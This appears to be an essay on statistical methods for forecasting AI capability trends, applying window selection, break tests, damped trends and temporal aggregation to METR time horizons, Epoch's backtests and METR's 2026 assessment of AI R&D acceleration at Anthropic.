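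For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short lead times. This result may not fully apply to METR's series, because a time horizon has far more measurement error than a market price, and measurement error is temporary. The random walk is unusually sensitive to such errors. Its slope is the average of successive changes, in which the middle values cancel out, so it depends only on the first and last points in the window. If the last point is 50% too high, the forecast starts 50% too high and its slope is too steep. When the lead time equals the length of the window, the forecast is 125% too high.

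A compromise called exponential smoothing starts the forecast from a weighted average of the latest measurement and the value that earlier data predicted for it. With equal weights on a logarithmic scale, the forecast in the example would start from 4.9 hours. The latest measurement should get more weight when the measurements are good and the real shocks are large.

### When to drop the old data

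A long window is best if the slope has stayed the same. Suppose instead that the slope changed by D, with n steps before the break and m steps since. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) works out the error one step ahead for a random walk with such a break. The following extension to any lead time is a simplified illustration and doesn't come from that paper.

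A short window uses only the m steps since the break. Its slope is right on average and has a variance of s²/m. A long window uses all m + n steps. Its slope has a smaller variance, s²/(m + n), but it mixes the old rate with the new one and so misses the new slope by D × n/(m + n) on average. The expected squared errors at lead time T are

short window: s²T + T² × s²/m

long window: s²T + T² × [s²/(m + n) + D²n²/(m + n)²]

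The short window is better when s²/m is smaller than the square bracket. Subtracting s²/(m + n) from both sides leaves s²n/(m(m + n)) on the left, and dividing by n²/(m + n)² gives

D² > s² × (1/m + 1/n)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between two slopes, one estimated before the break and one after. Old data are worth dropping when the true change in slope is larger than the typical error in estimating it.

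For example, in the eight invented points from the beginning, the horizon doubled in each of the first four steps and tripled in each of the last three, so n is 4, m is 3 and D is 0.585 doublings per step. The short window is better if s is below 0.77 doublings, meaning that a typical six-month step differs from the trend by less than a factor of 1.7.

The lead time cancels out, so if the new slope lasts through the forecast period, the same window is best for forecasting next month and three years ahead. The choice of window matters far more at three years, because the difference between the two errors grows with T², but a longer lead time is not in itself a reason to use a longer history. The obvious reason to prefer the old trend for distant forecasts is that the new slope may not last.

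A forecaster doesn't know D and sees only the difference between two estimated slopes, which noise exaggerates on average. When the two windows are equally good, the observed difference will typically be about 1.4 times its standard error, while a conventional test for a break requires about 2 times. It can therefore make sense to forecast with the new slope before a test confirms a break.

### When nobody knows the date or size of the break

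*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) studies the general case, a regression whose coefficients and noise may both change at some date. It shows that a window reaching back past the break can forecast better than one limited to the data since the break, which had been the standard advice. The older data may reduce the error from variance by more than they increase the error from bias. The best window includes more old data when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, or when the series has become noisier since.

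A forecaster can therefore keep only part of the old data. In the eight-point example, including just one step from before the break (n = 1 in the rule) helps once the typical noise exceeds a factor of about 1.4. With noise between 1.4 and 1.7, keeping one old step works best, followed by dropping all the old data, then keeping all of it.

Pesaran and Timmermann also tested practical methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. One method estimated the date and size of the break and calculated the ideal balance between bias and variance. It usually did slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break, because it relied on more imprecisely estimated quantities. Even the date was hard to estimate. When a large break came after 75 of 100 observations, the average estimate was 62.

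Estimating the date of a break still helped when the break was large. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, without dating the break, worked best. Every window includes the latest observations and only the longer ones include the oldest, so averaging gives recent data more weight. On the eight points, the windows run from the last step alone to all seven steps. Averaging their slopes gives growth by a factor of 7.4 a year, between the recent rate of 9 and the full-window rate of 5.7.

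Pesaran and Pick calculate how averaging compares with a forecast that uses all the data, for 100 observations. Averaging adds less than 1% of the noise variance to the expected squared error if there was no break, and saves about 31% if the slope changed by one standard deviation of the noise ten observations before the end. They also tried averaging on weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures, where it had the lowest error on average, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

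These studies had far more data than AI forecasters do. METR's January 2026 table gives results on the new tasks for 14 models, 11 of which set a record when they came out. With so few points, any estimate of the date and size of a break will be poor, which makes averaging more attractive.

### Letting the recent slope fade

All of these methods choose one slope and apply it at every lead time. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, objected to this practice. They noted that most methods let a trend continue unabated however far ahead the forecast looks, while studies of accuracy favoured shrinking or ignoring trends that were unlikely to last. Their alternative, the damped trend, keeps only a fraction φ of the slope at each step. A slope of b then adds

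b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^T)

over a lead time of T, compared with b × T for an undamped trend.

They tested the damped trend on 1,001 series, and it has held up well since. In *Exponential smoothing*, a later review of the field, Gardner concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. The method succeeds partly because it is flexible. It becomes an ordinary trend when φ = 1 and a forecast of no change when φ = 0. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) found that fitting the method to data usually selected one of its special cases. Its good record therefore shows the value of using the data to choose how much to damp a trend, but doesn't prove that most trends fade gradually.

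In the original method, forecast growth gradually falls towards zero, which is probably too pessimistic for a series that has grown exponentially since 2019. A variant starts from the recent slope and moves gradually towards the historical one. If 95% of the gap between the two slopes remains after each month, the recent slope gets about 84% of the weight in a six-month forecast, 73% over a year and 44% over three years.

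Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, show that φ can be read as a measure of how persistent the trend is. In this variant, keeping 95% is like assuming a 5% chance each month that the recent pace ends and the old one returns. The recent pace then has about a 74% chance of lasting six months and a 16% chance of lasting three years. Here the lead time does affect how much history to use, because a longer forecast leaves more time for the recent pace to end.

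### METR's rival doubling times

METR's table of January 2026 gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The series since 2019 combines results on an old and a new set of tasks, because METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new one. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time, which was 108.9 days since 2024 on the old set. That difference alone changes a three-year forecast by a factor of about five. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend because their mix of difficulty is slightly different.

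The window rule gives a rough test of whether noise justifies keeping the older data. The record covers about five years before 2024 and about two years from then to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the table. The slope is 4.12 doublings a year since the start of 2024 and 1.86 over the whole record, a difference of 2.26. The true break would be larger, since the 1.86 already includes the recent years. The short window is better unless s is above 2.7 doublings, meaning that a typical year strays from the trend by a factor of 6.5. The noisiest record in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing, had a typical deviation of a factor of 2.3. Noise alone is therefore a weak argument for the slower trend, though people picked 2024 after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

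A window can also be much too short. In the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from six months of results. At that rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 18 million in three years.

The next table starts from METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. It compares the fast and slow trends with a third forecast, whose growth rate starts at the fast rate and closes 5% of the remaining gap to the slow rate each month.

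| Lead time | Doubling every 196.5 days | Fading slope | Doubling every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 hours | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 year | 19 hours | 61 hours | 93 hours |
| 3 years | 254 hours | 2,060 hours | 28,200 hours |

The two trends differ by a factor of about 2.2 after six months and about 110 after three years. At 167 working hours a month, the three-year forecasts correspond to tasks of about six weeks, one year and 14 years.

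The 95% is an assumption, and it matters more at longer lead times. Keeping 90% or 98% instead changes the six-month forecast only to 18 or 21 hours, but it changes the three-year forecast to 800 or 7,000 hours. The forecast also depends on the rate to which the slope fades. If the slope faded to zero, as in the original method, the time horizon would level off below 500 hours and never reach three months of work.

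So a six-month forecast can reasonably use the recent slope almost unchanged. A three-year forecast depends most on how long the recent pace will last, which is hard to infer from past time horizons. An argument about causes may help more. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning faster than their total computing budget, but not indefinitely. If this is right, the slope should fade, perhaps sooner than 5% a month implies.

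### One new result

Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, provided an early test of the two trends. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the slower trend predicts 6.9 hours for that date and the faster one predicts 9.4 hours. METR's estimate was higher than both, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

This is some evidence for the faster trend, but it isn't conclusive. The predictions differ by only 37%, while METR's 95% interval for the starting point ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The faster trend predicts 5 hours from the bottom of that interval, and the slower trend predicts nearly 16 from the top. The two models share much of this uncertainty, but some of the error is specific to one model. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slower trend's prediction. The interval for Opus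 4.6 is also especially wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to test it.

Even with perfect measurement, the ordinary shocks of a random walk would remain. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its chart on the same day as Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six and a half hours, below the slower trend. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a few months later, the frontier in February would have seemed to support the seven-month doubling time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a forum post, notes more generally that the trend is visible over several years but disappears in the noise over shorter periods.

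The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 also predates METR's March correction, while the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes it. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Using the old calculation for both models, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.7 in 73 days, rather than the 2.2 obtained by mixing the two calculations, which puts Opus 4.6 even further above both trends.

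The next record was also evidence against the slower trend. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly reached at least 16 hours. For the day METR added it, the slower trend predicted 9.5 hours and the faster one 19.4. The result doesn't show how fast growth has been, because the tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes how a METR researcher faced the same choice before METR had measured Opus 4.6. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the researcher raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. On a logarithmic scale, this gives the recent slope between a tenth and a sixth of the weight, depending on whether the recent doubling time is 88.6 or 108.9 days. If the gap between the recent and long-run slopes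 had instead been assumed to shrink by 5% each month, the recent slope would have had about 70% of the weight over the same period, and the forecast would have been 45 to 68 hours. Within about a month, the researcher wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

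## Deciding whether the trend has changed

How much weight to give a recent slope depends on whether the pace of progress has really changed. Statisticians have several ways to look for such a change, but all of them are less reliable with records as short as AI's.

### How to look for a break

The usual method compares two descriptions of the same data. One is a straight line, y = a + b × t. The other is a line that bends at some date τ:

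y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until τ and b + c afterwards. The forecaster tries every possible date for τ and keeps the one with the smallest errors. Another term can raise everything after τ by a fixed amount, which allows for a jump as well as a change in slope.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, since setting c to zero gives the straight line back. A closer fit is therefore not enough to show a break. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

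BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The description with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, c and τ, so it lowers the BIC only if it reduces RSS by more than about 9% with 100 data points, or about 40% with eight.

A 40% reduction is a less demanding test than it sounds, because noise often produces one in such a short series. If the true trend is straight, the errors are independent and the forecaster tests a single date chosen in advance, noise alone will produce a reduction this large about one time in eight. Trying every date and keeping the best raises that rate.

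Significance tests have the same weakness. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated at ten dates, would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the results were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated that if the average growth rate may have changed at any date in the middle 70% of a long record, the rates before and after that date must differ by about three standard errors, rather than the usual two, to count as significant.

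Even that correction doesn't account for choices people make before they run a test. They usually look for a break because a new model has surprised them, and then they test for a break at that model. They also follow dozens of benchmarks and pay most attention to the ones that bend. Backtests help because a bend fitted to noise will usually predict later data badly, but they need models from after the break, which may take a year or more to arrive.

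Knowing how often trends changed suddenly in the past also helps. AI Impacts, a research group, searched 38 technological trends for discontinuities, or sudden jumps, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Katja Grace reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that ten events had each brought more than a century of progress at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, did this for the energy in a kilogram of explosive. About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this size, but the researchers had picked many of them because they looked discontinuous, so the share among all technologies is probably much lower.

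This base rate is a reason to doubt claims of very large jumps. It is less relevant to AI's recent record, where the possible changes amount to months of progress rather than centuries and forecasters care more about the slope than the level. Farmer and Lafond's cost records are more relevant because they include breaks in slope, which did little harm to forecasts based on long windows of data.

### Eight curves and four measures

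By April 2026, enough models had come out since 2024 for a backtest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the January 2026 set of tasks
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several sets of problems, including FrontierMath
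- an index that Epoch built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch prepared each series in four ways, because the choice of data points can itself create a bend. One version kept only models that set a record when they came out. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either by holding the last record until the next one or by drawing a straight line between records. Without daily values, a period with many releases counts for more than one with few, and frequent releases can look like fast progress.

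Epoch then fitted these curves:

| Curve | Value at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend, chosen by BIC | Changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
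| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from late 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

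The backtest used an expanding window. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict everything later, then added one observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the process to the end of the record. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. At each step Epoch measured the error on the next data point and on all points within three, six, nine and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main test beforehand, so it could not select the main test based on the results.

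Epoch also checked whether the choice of best curve depended on any single AI model. It repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record for the daily series. Epoch counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could show that progress had sped up but couldn't determine the exact growth rate. Its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

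This is good evidence of a change, because Epoch tested the curves on models it had left out of the fit. The test still involves some hindsight. The expanding window keeps later scores out of each fit, but Epoch chose the curves in 2026, and few forecasters in early 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Epoch also couldn't isolate the cause, because developers began using more computing power to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning in training over the same few months.

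On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. One reason may be that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. Another is that the record includes only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a real break would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

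Curves that predicted about equally well six months ahead give completely different forecasts several years ahead. The reasoning split continues at a constant pace, while the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

### How one model gave two slope ratios

Nine days before Epoch published its study, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to mark another break. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on the company's own index, the AECI, and Mythos Preview was well above it. Anthropic calculated how much the slope had changed, with the break at either of two earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the results, in AECI points a year:

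| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break one model later, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, hardly changes the slope before the break, because many models determine it. The slope after the break more than doubles, from 28.8 to 67.4 points a year, because almost the same rise is spread over less than half the time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6, so the first slope gives a rise of 10.6 points and the second a rise of 11.3 points.

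A slope over 61 days is also very sensitive to errors in the scores and to the announcement date. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, the later slope would be too high by 12 points a year with the break at Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 with the break at Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had announced the model 30 days later, the same 11.3-point gain would have given a ratio of 2.9 instead of 4.28.

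The chart itself suggests a smaller jump. Forecasting AI Futures read the scores as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, a rise of 8 points. That would be 48 points a year, or about three times the old slope. The post calculated that at triple the pace, METR's time horizon would double every month and reach more than five years of human work by the end of 2026. The author didn't think this likely and suspected that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

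Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. Extending that line from Opus 4.6's score of 153 gives about 156 for that date, five points below Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's size may explain the difference. According to leaked information, it belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If so, the larger model brought some future progress forward, and Anthropic couldn't repeat that increase in size every two months.

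A forecaster who kept only record scores would have missed this evidence, because Opus 4.7 didn't set a record. The evidence doesn't rule out a faster trend, however, because Anthropic must have trained most of Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could have helped much. In April, the data fitted a single jump about as well as a lasting change in slope.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

By November, seven more months of results were available. METR had also worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025.

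That is close to Anthropic's April ratio with the break at Opus 4.5. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, almost exactly the 28.8 from April. The slope of 67.4 points a year did not last. The longer of the two windows gave a far better forecast, even though both contained very few models.

Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its document on its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

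These internal models also help to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that claim hard to maintain. But there may have been both a jump and a change in slope, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. If the earlier slope was 15.5 points a year, the new one would be about 25 instead of 29, which would lower a forecast for the coming year by four points.

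Accounts of the report give different ranges because METR answered more than one question. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to the growth of AECI scores. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times that rate wouldn't be surprising. Zvi calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but the passage he quotes from METR presents it as a judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the AECI estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. If that is right, the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as noise in the scores does.

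Bot Mutiny also reports an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

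METR also listed reasons why its estimate of the speed-up could be too low or too high, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, more automation of research could raise them again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

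Slow early growth can inflate any ratio of slopes. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15.5, the same recent slope of 29 would give a ratio of about 1.45, even though the recent models would be no different. A forecast for next year avoids this problem if it uses the recent slope directly, but not if it assumes the slope will gradually return to its old value.

The ratio also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the pace has doubled, let alone whether AI was responsible. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier assessment, METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

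According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised after METR's report that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. On 10 November, the company said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is partly a forecast.

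### What may have caused the speed-up

A slope can't show why progress sped up, but forecasters need to know, because the possible causes have different implications for the coming year.

METR attributes most of the current speed-up, roughly 80%, to AI-assisted research, though this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that a faster increase in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the gains in Mythos Preview came from human research, which Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm. AI assistance may therefore have added to a speed-up that began for other reasons.

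The hard part is estimating how much faster a whole company progresses when AI helps its individual researchers. In an informal poll in spring 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Even a real fourfold gain in productivity would make progress less than four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

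Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made very different estimates of that effect. As Forecasting AI Futures reports, Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times. Greenblatt thought that a gain of four times would already increase the pace by a factor of 1.75. A simple formula makes the two comparable:

pace = u^e

Here u is the productivity gain, and e measures how much that gain speeds up progress. Anthropic's estimate implies an e of about 0.19, and Greenblatt's about 0.40. According to The Indian Express, by October staff with access to the best internal model estimated their productivity gain at about 12 times. For that gain, the formula gives progress 1.6 times as fast with Anthropic's value of e and 2.7 times as fast with Greenblatt's.

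METR's estimate of about 2 lies between them, but this only weakly supports the estimate. The poll compares current work with work without any AI, while METR's baseline is a period when staff already had some AI help. METR also considered the poll very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the models improve, and a forecast that extends the recent slope for a year will be too low. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

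Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up, as the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public ECI, the frontier's slope roughly doubled in 2024, but the change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores even without the internal models. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be the same change that OpenAI went through earlier, caused in both cases by large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

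This would also help explain why METR found a smaller speed-up across all developers, since some of them had already sped up before October 2025. The timing is a difficulty, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its slope changed. The explanation works only if Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to apply the method on a large scale. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's models should gain about 29 AECI points again over the coming year, without a further increase in pace.

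Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued for a third explanation, higher spending. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because money also pays for researchers, data, experiments and the running of AI agents. Progress that depends on rising budgets will slow when budgets rise more slowly. The slope would then drift back towards its old value of 15.5 points a year. If it returned to that value, Anthropic's models would be about 13 points lower after a year than the recent slope predicts. The slope could also fall back if part of the speed-up came from a one-time move to larger models.

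The speed-up may also cover a narrower range of tasks than the scores suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the research tasks that OpenAI's staff actually give to AI. The length of task that the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. These results come from a different company and a different kind of task, so they don't contradict METR, which limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But they are a good reason not to apply the 1.9 to AI's usefulness in general.

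Over the next six months, continuing the recent slope would add about 14 points to Anthropic's score, and an immediate return to the old slope would add about 8. This difference is small enough that the disagreement about causes matters mainly for longer forecasts.

### A faster trend in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts need. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, newer models had exceeded the revised trend too.

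AISI's first estimate of the doubling time, eight months, implies growth by a factor of 2.8 a year, and its revised estimate, 4.7 months, implies a factor of 5.9. A one-year forecast at the first rate would therefore have been less than half as high as one at the revised rate, and even the revised rate was too slow for the newest models. Those models' results could reflect a lasting change in slope or a jump from a few unusually strong models, as on the AECI. Cybersecurity tasks are also easy to score automatically, so they can't show whether AI has sped up on work that is harder to check.

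## How the choice of periods alters the trend

AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell as newer models came out. Such an estimate can also change without new data, depending on how forecasters divide the record into months, years or eras and which models they count in each.

### What averaging gains and loses

Combining observations into longer periods, known as temporal aggregation, reduces noise. If monthly measurements have independent errors of typical size s, the average of k months has a typical error of s/√k. A yearly average is therefore about 3.5 times as precise as one month's measurement, and an outlier affects it less.

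The slope doesn't become any more accurate, though, because averaging leaves fewer points to fit. When a forecaster fits a straight line to n evenly spaced points, averaging them first in groups of k multiplies the variance of the slope by

(n² − 1)/(n² − k²)

With 24 months of data, fitting a trend to quarterly averages instead of monthly values raises the variance of the estimated slope by about 1%, and yearly averages raise it by 33%. Yearly averages leave only two points, too few to detect a bend in the trend or estimate the size of the errors. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the measurements share, such as the bias from a set of tasks that happens to suit AI models.

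Averaging also blurs breaks in a trend. With the eight invented points from the beginning grouped in pairs, growth seemed to speed up gradually. If the pairs start one point later, leaving out the first and last points, the averages are 3, 12 and 96. These grow by a factor of 4 and then 8, so moving the start of each period makes the speed-up look sudden.

### Momentum that isn't there

Averages can also create a pattern that the original data don't have. Suppose a capability index stays at 100 until the end of June 2025, then jumps to 110 and stays there. Its yearly averages are 100 for 2024, 105 for 2025 and 110 for 2026. One jump looks like two years of steady growth, and a forecaster who sees only the averages might expect another 5 points in 2027.

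The economist Holbrook Working examined the general case. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, considered a random walk with independent steps. Call the monthly steps u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and average the months in pairs. The change from the first pair to the second is

½u₂ + u₃ + ½u₄

and the change from the second pair to the third is

½u₄ + u₅ + ½u₆

Both changes include half of u₄, so they tend to move together. Their correlation is ¼ divided by 1½, or about 0.17. For averages over k months, the same calculation gives a correlation of

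(k² − 1)/(2(2k² + 1))

The correlation between successive changes in the average is 0.21 for quarters and 0.247 for years, and it approaches 0.25 as the periods get longer. In yearly averages, about a quarter of one year's unusually fast growth therefore seems to carry over into the next, even though the monthly steps are uncorrelated.

The correlation helps someone who has only the averages, because part of last year's change will show up in this year's average. Someone who also has the December value can forecast better, since that value already includes the whole change, and adding momentum to it would count the change twice. A San José State University page on the effect recommends using the value at a fixed point in each period, such as the end, instead of the average, although a single value keeps all of its measurement noise.

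METR's time horizons and the ECI attach each score to a release date, so they avoid the problem unless someone averages them later. Figures for revenue, spending and usage are more exposed because they often cover a whole quarter or year. The effect may also explain some of the correlation between shocks that Farmer and Lafond found in technology costs, if some of their yearly figures are annual averages.

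### Forecasting at several period lengths

Business forecasters have faced this choice for decades, because a company may need one forecast for next month's deliveries and another for next year's budget. One of their methods, the Aggregate-Disaggregate Intermittent Demand Approach (ADIDA), is designed for products that sell irregularly. It totals sales over longer periods, forecasts the next total and divides that forecast among the shorter periods. For example, a spare part with monthly sales of 0, 0, 3, 0, 1 and 2 has quarterly sales of 3 and 3. A forecast based on the quarterly figures would be 3 for the next quarter, or one a month, which would be hard to see in the monthly figures.

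Longer blocks don't always give better forecasts, so it is hard to choose a block length. The Multiple Aggregation Prediction Algorithm (MAPA) applies exponential smoothing to the same series at several block lengths, such as months, quarters and years, and combines the results into one forecast.

*Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for making forecasts for periods of different lengths add up. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 50 and 60 for the two halves of next year, but a separate forecast for the whole year gives 130. In the simplest version of the method, the yearly forecast has twice the error variance of a half-year forecast. The method finds the smallest adjustments, allowing for those variances, that make the figures agree. It raises the half-year forecasts to 55 and 65 and lowers the yearly one to 120.

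This version had a lower average error than separate forecasts for each length on 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, a contest between forecasting methods. The reduction was 25% to 33% for the yearly total and 3% to 4% for single months, depending on the underlying method.

Most of the improvement in the yearly forecasts came from using monthly data. Adding up 12 monthly forecasts alone reduced the yearly error by 20% to 29%, because the yearly series had so few points. This supports using monthly rather than yearly data to forecast one year ahead.

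Longer lead times can reverse the advantage of shorter periods. In a simulation by Athanasopoulos and colleagues with only four years of data, adding up monthly forecasts from exponential smoothing predicted the next year about 21% better than forecasting from yearly totals. With 40 years of data and forecasts up to ten years ahead, adding up the months gave errors 2.5 times as large as using yearly totals. The smoothing method didn't match the process that generated the data, and small mistakes in a monthly model can build up over 120 steps. When the true model was used, the period length hardly mattered.

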